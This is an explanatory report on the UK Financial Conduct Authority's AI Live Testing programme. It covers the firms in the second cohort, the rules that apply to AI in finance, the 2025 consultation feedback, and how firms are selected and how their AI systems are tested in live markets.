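# The FCA's AI Live Testing programme and its second cohort

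## The April 2026 announcement and the rules behind it

AI Live Testing is a voluntary programme in which financial firms in the United Kingdom run AI systems on real customers or in real markets. The firms get help from their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and from its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The FCA admits firms in groups called cohorts, one for each application round. In a speech at UK FinTech Week on 21 April 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, named the eight firms in the second cohort: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS.

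Applications opened in January, and the firms began testing in April. According to the FCA (2026), testing will finish by the end of the year, and an evaluation report will follow in the first quarter of 2027. The products range from credit score insights to agentic payments, which an AI system plans and makes with limited human input.

In the same speech, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, Rusu (2026) said the FCA would publish examples of good and poor practice but that there would be "no new rules" on AI. That policy helps explain the programme. Without rules specific to AI, each firm has to work out what the general rules require of a particular model, and a live test is one place where it can ask the FCA.

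### The regulator and its objectives

The FCA regulates conduct, meaning how firms sell, lend, advise, trade and handle complaints. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, building societies and insurers. Barclays answers to both. Many smaller firms, such as brokers and payment companies, answer only to the FCA.

The FCA has three operational objectives in law: to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of markets, and to promote competition in the interests of consumers. Since 2023 it has also had a secondary objective, to support the international competitiveness and growth of the UK economy. The FCA told the Treasury in the *Response from the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that it pursues this secondary objective while pursuing the other three, and that it publishes a report on its progress.

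In December 2024 the government wrote to the FCA about its plans for growth, and on 16 January 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, replied to the Prime Minister with three pages of measures. His letter, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), includes a commitment to "Avoid additional regulations for AI by relying on existing frameworks." Rathi listed this among the things the FCA already planned to do, not among its new offers, and the FCA had taken the same position in its *AI Update* of April 2024. The new offers included a promise that, in future consultations on consumer protection, the FCA would ask whether the existing Consumer Duty was enough before writing anything further.

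Rathi made all this conditional on ministers and Parliament accepting "that there will be failures", and the letter raised the idea of metrics for how much failure the system could tolerate. *UK finance regulator warns government over 'harm' from reduced regulation* (Reggiori Wilkes and James, 2025), a Reuters report, described the letter as a warning of more harm to consumers and businesses. The letter's passage on failures covers the FCA's whole caseload and does not single out AI.

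### How existing rules reach an AI system

UK financial rules mostly apply to what a firm does, regardless of the technology it uses. A lender that turns down an applicant owes that person the same treatment whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. The law firm WilmerHale, in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), describes firms' task as mapping each use of AI onto familiar regulatory building blocks. Three of those blocks matter most.

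**The Consumer Duty** is a set of FCA rules that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to the FCA's summary in its AI guidance, firms must design products that meet their target customers' needs and give fair value, communicate in a way that meets customers' information needs, and provide the support customers need.

*Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard for its clients, asks whether a lender that uses a model can explain to a customer why it declined them or charged them a particular rate. A firm that can report only that a score fell below a threshold will struggle to answer. The firm also has to look at results across many customers, because the FCA expects firms to test the outcomes of AI-driven decisions, including whether a price that a model helped to set is fair value. The Consumer Duty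 sets no technical standard for how much of a model's working a firm must be able to explain, so two careful lenders could reasonably settle on different levels of detail. The Duty also covers only retail business. A bank that uses a model purely to deal with other institutions has to look to the FCA's broader Principles for Businesses, such as the duty to act with skill, care and diligence.

**The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)** makes named senior people personally accountable for parts of a regulated firm. For example, if a bank's fraud-detection model blocks legitimate payments for a month before anyone notices, the FCA can look for the senior manager whose written responsibilities cover that system, and that person is potentially liable for the failure.

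Finding the right person to name is hard because there is no senior manager role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect the responsibility to fall to the head of operations or the head of risk at banks and larger firms, but in the spring of 2026 neither regulator had said which of them should hold it. *The AI Revolution* (2026), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 84% of firms had given responsibility for AI to a named individual. Those named were executives at 72% of firms, developers and data scientists at 64% and business users at 57%. Many firms must therefore have named several people, but a data scientist is not usually a senior manager under the regime.

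The regime changed while the second cohort was testing. Most of the first phase of reforms took effect on 24 April 2026, three days after Rusu's speech, and further parts followed on 10 July and 1 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). The reforms mainly reduce the burden on firms. The list of changes in the FCA's policy statement, *PS26/6*, includes criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities and the thresholds above which a firm faces the regime's stricter tier, but it doesn't include AI. A second phase will go further, but it needs amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*. In late 2026, as before the announcement, the basic principle is that a named person answers for the part of the business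 in which the AI system runs.

**Operational resilience rules** deal with breakdowns. They require the firms they cover to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they could allow before the harm became intolerable. Firms must also map the technology and suppliers each service depends on and test the service against disruption scenarios. Full compliance has been required since March 2025.

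Here the AI is often supplied by another company. For example, a payment company might screen transactions with a model it rents from a supplier, which runs the model on a third company's cloud. If the cloud goes down, the payment company must either stop payments or let them through unscreened, and it should have decided in advance which to do and for how long. Addleshaw Goddard cite the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 as proof that the risk is real. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, told an industry audience in June that firms must properly map their dependencies on model providers, and that 98% of the operational incidents reported to the FCA in the previous year related to technology and cyber issues. That figure covers every kind of technology failure, so it is weak evidence about AI specifically.

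Mapping is also difficult in practice. The FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and said that judging whether a supplier's AI activities fit their own risk frameworks was a "challenge" for them, as MLex reported in *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA added no new expectations. The Treasury made the more substantial change in July 2026, when it designated the first critical third parties, according to Latham & Watkins. Designating a technology company gives the FCA and the Bank of England powers over it, even though it is not a financial firm. Until then the regulators had to rely on each financial firm to manage its own suppliers.

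Since May 2024 the PRA has also applied a supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, to banks. It sets out principles for classifying, governing and independently validating models. Barclays therefore already has a written standard for checking its models when it enters a live test. The FCA has no direct equivalent, so a firm regulated only by the FCA has to infer a standard from general rules on governance and risk management.

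### What the FCA has said about enforcement

Rathi explained the policy's reasoning at the Financial Times Global Banking Summit in December 2025. He said the frontier of AI moves "every three to six months", too fast for traditional rule-making. Starling Insights reported in *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) that he also cited the European Union, which had paused parts of its AI Act, as a warning about detailed rules that quickly go out of date. The European example is weaker than it sounds. The requirements for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, look set to wait until December 2027, but Latham & Watkins attribute this to standards and guidance that still have to be issued, which suggests slow preparation more than rules overtaken by technology.

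At the same summit Rathi told bankers that the FCA would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* quotes him as saying it would step in for "egregious failures that are not dealt with". Coverage often omits the words "that are not dealt with". City AM's *FCA launches ‘safe space’ for AI*, for example, says the FCA would act only on egregious failures. Under the full wording, the FCA might not act even on a grave failure if the firm caught and fixed it, which gives firms a reason to monitor their systems closely.

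Rathi's remark at a conference waived no rule, and the FCA kept all its powers. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) had already explained that firms using AI risk enforcement for breaching their existing obligations, and that the absence of an AI rulebook does not reduce that risk. By October 2026 the mood among lawyers had shifted. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported warnings that the FCA would turn to supervision and enforcement over failings it had detected at more than 200 companies. This is a forecast by lawyers, who have clients to advise, and not an FCA announcement, but it is hard to reconcile with a relaxed reading of what Rathi said.

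The FCA has largely kept to its policy, though Rathi conceded in June 2026 that "in some areas, we will still need detailed rules". In July the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned on the long-term effects of AI in retail finance, recommended no AI-specific regulation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* concluded that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers rules would stay unchanged, but that how they apply to autonomous AI would be clarified. In October the FCA published the examples that Rusu had promised in April, in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws partly on AI Live Testing.

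### The AI Lab: a sandbox and a live test

AI Live Testing is part of the FCA's AI Lab, which opened in October 2024. Within the Lab, the AI Spotlight displays firms' experiments, the AI Input Zone collects written responses, and the AI Sprint gathered views from industry, academics, regulators and consumer representatives at a two-day meeting in January 2025. In the other two main parts, firms build or run AI systems.

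The Supercharged Sandbox is for early experiments. A firm gets a secure cloud workspace with powerful processors, software tools, mentors and synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real financial ones. No real customers take part. AI Live Testing is for firms that already have a proof of concept (a working version that shows the idea is feasible) and that the FCA describes as ready to use it in live markets. The stakes are much higher in a live test, because a bad decision by a lending model may leave a real person without a loan.

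The sandbox accepted 21 organisations from 199 applicants for its second intake, which runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page. The chip company Nvidia supplies computing power and software, on a platform from the British company NayaOne. The AI developer Anthropic gives participants access to its Claude models. The FCA says a place in the sandbox does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product.

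In April, Rusu described the Lab as a single route from proof of concept to market testing, and said that firms credited it with cutting their development time from a year to three months. Rusu did not say how many firms had reported this or how they had measured the saving, so the claim is best read as a testimonial. In practice, the route is looser. The sandbox's selection criteria include a credible path to adoption or live-market testing, but a firm need not finish the sandbox before it enters AI Live Testing, and Scottish Widows is in the 2026 intake of both.

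## The proposal to test AI in live markets, April to September 2025

In April 2025, the FCA published an engagement paper, *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), and asked for comments by 10 June. It wanted to help firms move from a proof of concept to a live product, and to work out with them how to show that an advanced AI model produces good outcomes. The FCA knew of no similar service elsewhere.

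### Trials that never reach customers

The FCA based its case on the contrast between how many firms used AI and how little of that use customers would have noticed. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of the 118 responding firms already used AI, and another 10% planned to start within three years. The most common use was improving internal processes, at 41% of firms, followed by cybersecurity at 37% and fraud detection at 33%. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, a measure that includes how many customers a system affects and how much it matters to business decisions.

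In September 2025, the FCA published its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (FS25/5). Firms that commented on the proposal described a problem they called "proof of concept paralysis", in which a trial shows that the technology works but the project then stops. For example, a bank might build an assistant that answers mortgage questions well in trials, but never launch it because nobody can tell the risk committee how the rules on financial advice apply. Respondents blamed regulatory uncertainty and a shortage of skills, and said some firms did not want to be the first to use AI in a sensitive area.

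The Bank of England heard something similar at roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), cautious risk teams and traditional ways of validating models were slowing deployment. Neither of the FCA's 2025 documents gives a count of stalled trials, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

A live test with the regulator can only address some of the causes. It may settle how a rule applies, but it won't supply engineers or replace the old, siloed systems that respondents to FS25/5 also complained about. Part of the legal difficulty is also outside the FCA's remit. Firms in the 2024 survey ranked data protection and privacy as their largest regulatory constraint, ahead of the Consumer Duty, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law.

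The Bank of England and the FCA published a new edition of the survey on 26 October 2026. The table shows its main figures, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), alongside those for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 (105 completed the full survey) |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI uses in operations and IT | about 22% | about 31% |
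| Share of AI uses supplied by another company | 33% | 39% |

The regulators cautioned that the two surveys differed in respondents and scope, so the rise from 75% to 86% may partly reflect who answered. Firms still seem to prefer internal uses. Of those that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 16% used them for automated communication with customers. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The agentic payments in the second cohort are therefore unusual for the industry.

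### The FCA's six open questions

The FCA listed six questions to explore with firms and admitted that they were hard to answer in a measurable way. The first, on validation, was which checks on a model's inputs and outputs would make a firm confident that the results will meet regulatory expectations. The FCA also asked how to assess robustness, meaning whether a model keeps performing when its inputs are messy or conditions change, and which metrics to use.

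The FCA also asked what should happen if nobody can explain a model's output or the model is not robust enough. Possible consequences ranged from an extra human check to keeping the model out of some markets. The FCA did not say which it favoured.

The FCA asked how to measure bias and how much of it a firm should remove for a given use. The second question is hard because no technical test can settle it. Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag suspicious claims, and 2% of claims in one region are fraudulent but 4% in another. A perfect model would flag twice as large a share of claims in the second region. If the insurer insisted on equal rates, it would have to investigate honest customers in the first region or let fraud through in the second. The insurer has to decide which kind of equality is fair for that product, and the FCA was asking for help with that decision.

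In one of the two remaining questions, the FCA asked how AI might affect different groups of consumers, including vulnerable ones, whose health or circumstances put them at greater risk of harm. A chatbot that shortens the wait for most customers may be useless to someone with dementia, and an average satisfaction score would not show that. In the other question, the FCA asked what processes firms have for dealing with poor or unintended outcomes. If an AI system wrongly blocks a payment, the customer needs someone who can release it, and the firm needs a way to find everyone else affected by the same error.

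The FCA said that AI Live Testing would not cover auditing, certification or corporate governance. It also said it was not seeking alignment with outside frameworks such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework. A firm that completes a test cannot present it as a certificate of safety.

### Judging a model by its outputs

The Engagement Paper said the programme would explore "output-driven validation methods", but the FCA did not define the term. Given the question about inputs and outputs, it seems to mean judging a model mainly by its outputs and less by how it produces them.

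In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of firms using AI already had some method of explaining their models. The two most common were feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input.

An invented example shows how Shapley values work. Suppose a fraud model gives the average payment a risk score of 10 and one particular payment a score of 60. Given only that payment's amount, the model would score it at 30. Given only its destination, the model would score it at 20. The amount therefore adds 20 points if it is included first (from 10 to 30) and 40 points if it is included second (from 20 to 60). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for the destination, and the two values add up to the 50 points by which this payment's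 score exceeds the average.

The bank now knows that the amount mattered most, but it still doesn't know whether the payment was fraudulent. To address this through output-driven validation, the bank would run the model on thousands of past payments with known outcomes, and count the frauds it missed and the legitimate payments it stopped. It would repeat the count for different groups of customers, alter the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply, and keep counting after launch.

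A big practical advantage of this approach is that it works on any model, including a large language model with billions of parameters or a product whose supplier keeps the details secret. Its weakness is that good results are only evidence about cases like the ones tested. A model might have learned to spot fraud from a type of phone that criminals prefer, and it would pass every test until they switched to different phones. Respondents to FS25/5 raised the general form of this problem, data drift, in which the data a model receives comes to differ from the data it learned from. They also warned that a model can behave very differently in use than it did during validation.

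### Who answered the FCA

The FCA received 67 responses and reported that respondents welcomed the plan. Only 15 came from regulated firms, which would be accountable for a live AI system. The other 52 came from consultancies, AI specialists, startups, universities, trade associations, large technology providers and others.

Many of these had something to sell, and a company that tests AI models has an obvious reason to support a programme that encourages banks to do the same. Advai, which became the FCA's technical partner, and Palindrome, which later joined the second cohort, both responded. Their support was not improper, and such companies know the subject well, but their approval is weak evidence that banks and insurers wanted the service. The FCA had partly invited this mix by particularly encouraging responses from technology and data executives and from suppliers of AI. None of the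 34 respondents that agreed to be named is a consumer organisation.

The split slightly understates the industry's representation, because the 52 include UK Finance, the main trade body for banks, and associations for wealth managers and investment firms. At the Prudential Regulation Authority's roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for the PRA to build its own sandbox and preferred the FCA's testing initiatives, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). This is better evidence of support for the programme than the 67 responses, but it doesn't show that those firms planned to join.

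FS25/5 is also limited as evidence because it summarises views with phrases such as "some respondents" and "a few respondents", and mostly does not separate regulated firms from the rest. For example, it reports that some respondents would accept good outcomes in place of an explanation, but readers cannot tell whether those were banks or software companies. The FCA also made clear that it was summarising respondents' opinions and not setting out its own policy.

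### How accurate a model must be

Respondents agreed that deciding when a model is ready for customers is difficult and partly subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy in predicting an outcome is enough compared with 95%, and how the answer should vary between uses.

Accuracy alone cannot settle this. If 1,000 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A model that catches 900 of the frauds but also blocks 4,900 honest payments is only 95% accurate, and may well be better. Before choosing between 90% and 95%, a firm has to decide which errors matter and how much each kind harms customers. Many respondents found it especially hard to apply the rules in credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection, where a small deviation can have a disproportionate effect. Many wanted scrutiny to depend on how critical the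 decision is and how much autonomy the model has, rather than on a statistical risk score.

A few respondents doubted that firms can adequately validate the most capable models. If they are right, a firm might do better with a simpler model that performs slightly worse but that it can test properly.

Technical teams often compare a model with the people who do the job now instead of choosing an absolute figure. Respondents asked whether matching a human is enough or whether the model should be significantly better. The argument for parity is that if the model makes no more mistakes than staff do, customers are no worse off and may gain from a faster or cheaper service. On this view, demanding perfection would keep a flawed human process in place. One firm said that, anecdotally, people expected an AI solution to be perfect or nearly so, even where it already did better than a human reasonably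 could.

The case for a higher standard depends on how the mistakes are spread. Fifty claims handlers make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch, while a single model repeats the same mistake on every similar claim until somebody notices. The model can therefore do more harm to one group of customers, even if its average error rate is the same as the staff's. A firm using the human benchmark should compare the pattern of errors as well as the total, which it can only do if it has carefully measured its staff's errors. The FCA didn't choose between the two standards in FS25/5.

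### Whether good results can replace an explanation

In support of output-driven validation, some respondents argued that the programme was an ideal place to find out when consistently good outcomes might be enough assurance, even if nobody can trace the model's reasoning step by step. Others said that less explainable models are harder to verify, audit and oversee, which makes firms hesitate to use them.

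The two sides have different audiences in mind. Outcome data can show a risk committee whether the model works across thousands of cases, but telling a rejected customer that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't explain why it turned them down. Respondents also pointed to regulatory requirements to show how an AI system reached a decision, which aggregate results cannot satisfy.

Some of them suggested a compromise in which riskier uses of AI require more explanation. Results alone could justify using a model to sort incoming emails, but a model that refuses insurance would have to provide reasons. This seems sensible and fits the Consumer Duty's concern with what customers need to understand, though someone would still have to decide how much explanation to require for uses between these two.

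### "Reasonable steps" for a senior manager

A senior manager's liability for a breach in their area depends on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it. A few respondents said that nobody knows what those steps are for an AI system. For example, reading the validation report might be enough, or the manager might have to understand the model well enough to challenge it. The respondents said this uncertainty slows approval and discourages the use of more advanced models, because managers fear the personal consequences.

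Addleshaw Goddard think a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT or risk. They advise each senior manager to assume that they may have to answer for AI tools in their own business area, as the head of mortgages might for a mortgage model.

AI Live Testing was not well placed to resolve this, because the FCA had excluded corporate governance questions from its scope. A participating firm could still learn what evidence about its own model the FCA found persuasive, and a manager could later point to that evidence, but the question stayed open for everyone else. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that in January 2026, four months after FS25/5, legal experts were still asking the FCA to fill gaps in the rules that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings.

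### When a supplier will not disclose how its model works

Respondents consistently raised the problem of models bought from outside suppliers. A supplier may be unable or unwilling to describe a model's algorithm, its margins of error or the known biases in its training data. It may also update a large model without telling the firms that use it, so a bank could test one version in March and be using another to serve customers in June. The bank still bears the regulatory risk if the FCA decides that it did too little testing.

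Some firms had responded by using only models they built themselves. This gives them the insight they need, but few firms can build a large language model, and the surveys suggest that the industry is relying more on outside suppliers. DIGIT reported that other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to Phoenix's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on a Financial Times story.

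A few respondents wanted AI Live Testing to explore what a firm must do when its supplier refuses to be transparent. Output-driven validation is a partial answer, because a firm can test a closed model on its own cases without the supplier's help and repeat the tests after each update it knows about. These tests reveal biases in the training data only where they affect the results. A large bank may be able to require disclosure by contract, but a small broker has little leverage over a major AI company. This presumably explains the call for minimum standards for AI suppliers that, according to RegAlert, came out of the late-2025 roundtables.

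The FCA did not say in FS25/5 how much testing would be enough. It returned to the subject in October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice, including a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*).

### What respondents asked for

The FCA ended FS25/5 with a list of suggestions and a promise to consider them. Applications for the first cohort had already opened on 9 July, a month after the deadline for comments, and they closed on 15 September, so the first applicants had little chance to benefit from any changes.

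The most successful request was for case studies. Most respondents wanted the FCA to encourage shared learning, and respondents repeatedly asked it to publish success stories, including anonymised ones. One said that firms "are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". The FCA had already planned to publish its findings, and the examples it released in October 2026 draw partly on AI Live Testing.

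Some respondents asked for standard performance benchmarks for AI in finance and anonymised figures showing the range that similar systems achieve. A lender could then see whether its model's error rate was normal. In April the FCA had offered only to explore benchmarks with individual participants, using lending as its example. The programme's design also makes an industry-wide benchmark difficult. The FCA planned for a varied group of five to ten firms in each cohort, so there may be only one or two systems of each kind to compare.

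A small number of firms wanted a safe harbour for disclosure, under which a firm that shared its findings, including its failures, would receive proportionate regulatory comfort. Failures are often a test's most useful results, and a firm that fears punishment has good reason to describe them vaguely. But a broad promise of leniency could leave harmed customers worse off if it weakened the firm's incentive to put things right. The FCA went ahead without a safe harbour. It expects participants to share all the information needed for the test, though it can offer comfort case by case through individual guidance or waivers.

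Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep its work with firms in AI Live Testing separate from supervision, so that firms could speak frankly to the testing team without their comments being passed to supervisors. FS25/5 contains no such assurance. In it, the FCA said it wanted to understand AI risks "as part of our regulatory and supervisory approach", which suggests that at least the general lessons will reach supervisors.

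The most ambitious proposal was for an AI incident repository, which the FCA would monitor and to which firms would submit anonymised performance data after deployment. Some respondents also wanted firms to track outcome drift (changes over time in who gets accepted, refused or flagged) as well as changes in the model itself. The programme adopted a small part of this by requiring participants to monitor their systems during the test and share relevant data with the FCA, but the FCA did not commit to a repository. A firm outside the cohorts that finds a serious fault in a widely used model therefore has no such repository through which to warn others.

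## How firms are chosen and how a test runs

Firms applied to the second cohort under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, which replaced the July 2025 version in January 2026. An applicant must meet five eligibility criteria and show that its product is mature enough. An FCA panel then chooses among the firms that qualify.

### Who can apply

To be eligible, a firm must produce and distribute financial products, or supply AI models that matter to financial services. It must actively use AI in the project it puts forward. The project must be material to financial services or markets, so AI for marketing, human resources, IT or legal work may not qualify. Firms mostly use AI internally, so this requirement could exclude much of the industry's AI use. The firm also needs a well-developed proof of concept. Finally, the project must be likely to further at least one of the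 FCA's operational objectives and have the potential to contribute to economic growth, even though growth is only a secondary objective in law.

Technology companies that the FCA doesn't regulate can take part, but if a project involves regulated activities, the FCA expects the participant to hold the necessary permissions already. A company that sells fraud-screening software to banks may need none, while a startup whose AI recommends investments to the public would have to get authorised first.

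The FCA counts a proof of concept as mature if the firm has built it, plans to deploy it within a few months, has identified the risks specific to its AI and has done some testing. The firm must also be able to show that AI governance principles influenced the design, and how it would test the model live against clearly defined risks. It must be willing to work openly with the FCA and Advai and share its findings.

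Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that answers questions about claims, and staff like it. The insurer isn't ready for live testing if it has only a general worry that the assistant might be wrong. It would be much closer if it had identified a specific danger, such as the assistant wrongly telling flood victims that their policy doesn't cover them, and had a plan to measure how often that happens.

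The FCA has relaxed its testing requirement for applicants. In April 2025 it proposed that firms demonstrate "effective pre-deployment testing" before they applied. The revised terms require only that a firm has done some testing and has "started considering" how to test for market readiness. This makes sense for a programme that helps firms design their tests, but it means the FCA and Advai have to catch more of the weaknesses after a firm joins.

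### How the FCA chooses

A panel drawn from different parts of the FCA selects the firms. It wants cohorts that broadly represent financial markets and include both smaller and larger firms. It also considers how innovative each project is compared with current practice, and how much consumers and markets might benefit. The FCA considers whether the test is feasible, whether there are enough resources and whether admitting a firm raises competition concerns. It gives no weights for these factors, so an outsider cannot tell why one eligible firm was chosen over another.

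Advai (2025) reported 52 applications for the first cohort. The FCA had planned to take five to ten firms but had left room for more.

The panel's aims also conflict to some extent. The most innovative products usually have the fewest established tests, so their developers find it harder to show readiness. A panel that favours innovation will also choose firms that are less typical of the industry, so even a cohort with a good mix of banks, startups and suppliers is a poor guide to how AI performs across UK finance.

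Applications for the second cohort opened on 19 January 2026 and were due to close on 2 March. The FCA later moved the deadline to 24 March, with decisions in early April and testing from late April. It had also extended the first round's deadline, from 20 August 2025 to 5 September and then to 15 September. The table compares the timetable in the July 2025 terms, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) summarised them, with the January 2026 terms and what the FCA did or announced afterwards.

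| | July 2025 terms | January 2026 terms | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second application window | Autumn 2025 | 19 January to 2 March 2026 | Closed 24 March 2026 |
| Length of the pilot | About 12 months | About 12 to 15 months | Testing ends by the end of 2026 |
| Length of each cohort | About 6 months | About 6 months | Late April to the end of 2026 at the latest |
| Evaluation report | After the 12 months | Towards the end of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |

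The evaluation is running almost a year late, as the FCA had proposed to publish it in spring 2026. The FCA said in the January terms that the testing and evaluation phase alone can take months. Customers use an AI system for only part of a cohort, because two preparatory phases come first.

### Why the FCA tests a system and not just a model

People often ask the FCA whether it is testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many companies build their products on. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, answers in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA looks at the whole AI system, because the risks and benefits of a use of AI "can only ever be understood" in context. The FCA defines an AI system as the model, its deployment context and main risks, its governance and human oversight, the methods for evaluating it, and the controls on its inputs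 and outputs.

For example, an investment bank and a pension provider might use the same language model, and it might make the same tax mistake in one answer out of a hundred. At the bank, the model drafts notes for analysts, who know the subject and correct them. At the pension provider, it answers customers directly, and a customer who trusts the wrong answer may withdraw their savings and face a large tax bill. A test of the model alone would give both firms the same result, even though the mistake is much more serious at the pension provider. The provider might solve the problem without changing the model, by sending every tax question to a trained adviser.

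The FCA's earlier definition, in Towers and Mueller's summer 2025 article *AI Live Testing*, described a system of people, processes and technologies that included the data pipeline, the route by which data reaches the model. The current definition doesn't name the pipeline, though input controls cover part of it. The article also put some questions ahead of bias and accuracy, including what the system is for and which remaining risks are acceptable. A firm has to answer these before it can say what a good test result would be.

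The FCA's approach examines one firm at a time, which makes it much better suited to checking whether a particular product is safe for its customers than to finding weaknesses that many firms share. If ten banks rely on the same foundation model, a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, but a test at one bank will reveal it only if it shows up in that bank's use.

### Discovery

Each participant works with FCA specialists in the relevant area of regulation and with experts in testing AI. In a hypothetical example from the FCA's 2025 proposal, a lender has built or bought a model that predicts credit risk, and hopes to lend to more customers without significantly increasing its losses.

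In the discovery phase, the lender describes the system and what it should achieve. It explains who oversees the model, how the technology fits together and what testing it has done. It also covers security, resilience, outsourcing and the likely effects on consumers and markets. If the model depends on data from another company, for instance, the lender would need to explain what happens when that data is late or wrong.

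The FCA and Advai use this information to discuss the main risks with the lender and what they mean under the rules. The model might refuse too many people from a particular group, or underestimate defaults in a recession because it learned from years of low unemployment. The discussion may include threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack or deceive the system, for example by learning which answers on the form raise the score.

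By the end of discovery, the FCA wants a shared understanding of the risks and the safeguards that will apply while the system is live. The lender should also understand better which rules are causing it difficulty.

Discovery also covers governance and accountability, including the role of human reviewers. In April 2025 the FCA excluded "corporate governance questions" from the programme, but the revised terms don't include that exclusion. A firm can now discuss who should be accountable for its system, though this doesn't settle what counts as "reasonable steps" for a senior manager.

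### Framework validation

The lender now submits its plans for testing before and after launch. They cover its methods, its guardrails (controls that stop or limit unwanted behaviour), the data it will monitor and its timetable. The FCA and Advai assess how well the plans deal with the risks found in the discovery phase.

"Validation" here applies to the test plan and does not certify that the model is fair. Suppose the lender plans to track only the overall approval rate. That rate could stay at 70% while approvals rose in London and fell in Wales, so the plan would miss a risk already on the list. The FCA and Advai might suggest improving the plan by breaking the rate down by region.

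This phase should identify the risks and metrics for the live test. It also establishes whether the test is practical. The FCA sets no pass mark and does not say whether a firm may go live while still disagreeing with the regulator about part of the plan. In practice the FCA has considerable influence because it can end a firm's participation.

### Live testing and joint evaluation

The lender itself then runs the model in the live market and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. The FCA may ask for monitoring information, and the lender, the FCA and Advai evaluate the findings together.

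In its April 2025 proposal, the FCA expected participants to share relevant monitoring data, but under the revised terms it "may ask" for the data. Either way, the evidence initially comes from the firm, which has an interest in a good result. The FCA and Advai can question the figures and request more, but the terms do not require them to collect their own. Agreeing the metrics in advance helps, because the lender cannot quietly drop a measure that turns out badly.

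How long a test runs depends on how soon there is enough data to judge the system's risks and benefits. A payment tool may produce thousands of results in a day, but a lending tool takes longer to judge because a borrower may take years to default. At the end, the firm gets a joint assessment to help it decide whether to expand, change or withdraw the product. The FCA gets material for its evaluation report and other work, but promises to seek the appropriate approvals before sharing confidential information externally.

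### What legal weight a test carries

The programme is not an audit, and a firm that finishes a test receives no certificate or finding that it has complied with the rules. Towers and Mueller explain that the FCA does not see approving or certifying models as part of its remit. They also describe the programme as voluntary and say it is not a supervisory or enforcement function. A bank therefore couldn't defend itself against a later complaint just by saying that its system had been through AI Live Testing.

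The FCA can offer more specific comfort, but it commits only to considering this where appropriate. The most modest form is individual guidance, which tells one firm how a rule applies to its circumstances. Under the FCA's Handbook, if a firm follows current written guidance in the situation it covers, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the part of the rule the guidance addresses. The guidance doesn't bind the courts or remove customers' rights, and it may no longer help if the firm changes its product. A firm can rely less on informal views the FCA gives in a meeting.

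A waiver stops a rule from applying to a firm, while a modification changes the rule for that firm. For example, if a rule requires a written risk warning before a sale and a firm wants to sell through a voice assistant, the FCA might modify the rule to let the assistant read the warning aloud and send the text straight afterwards.

The FCA can waive or modify a rule for a firm under section 138A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, if the firm applies or consents. The FCA must be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome for the firm or would fail to achieve its purpose, and that changing it would not harm the FCA's operational objectives, which include protecting consumers. The FCA normally has to publish the decision, so rivals can see what a firm has obtained. It cannot use this power to set aside data protection or equality law, which matters a great deal for a lending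 model, so a firm whose main problem is with those laws needs an answer from another body.

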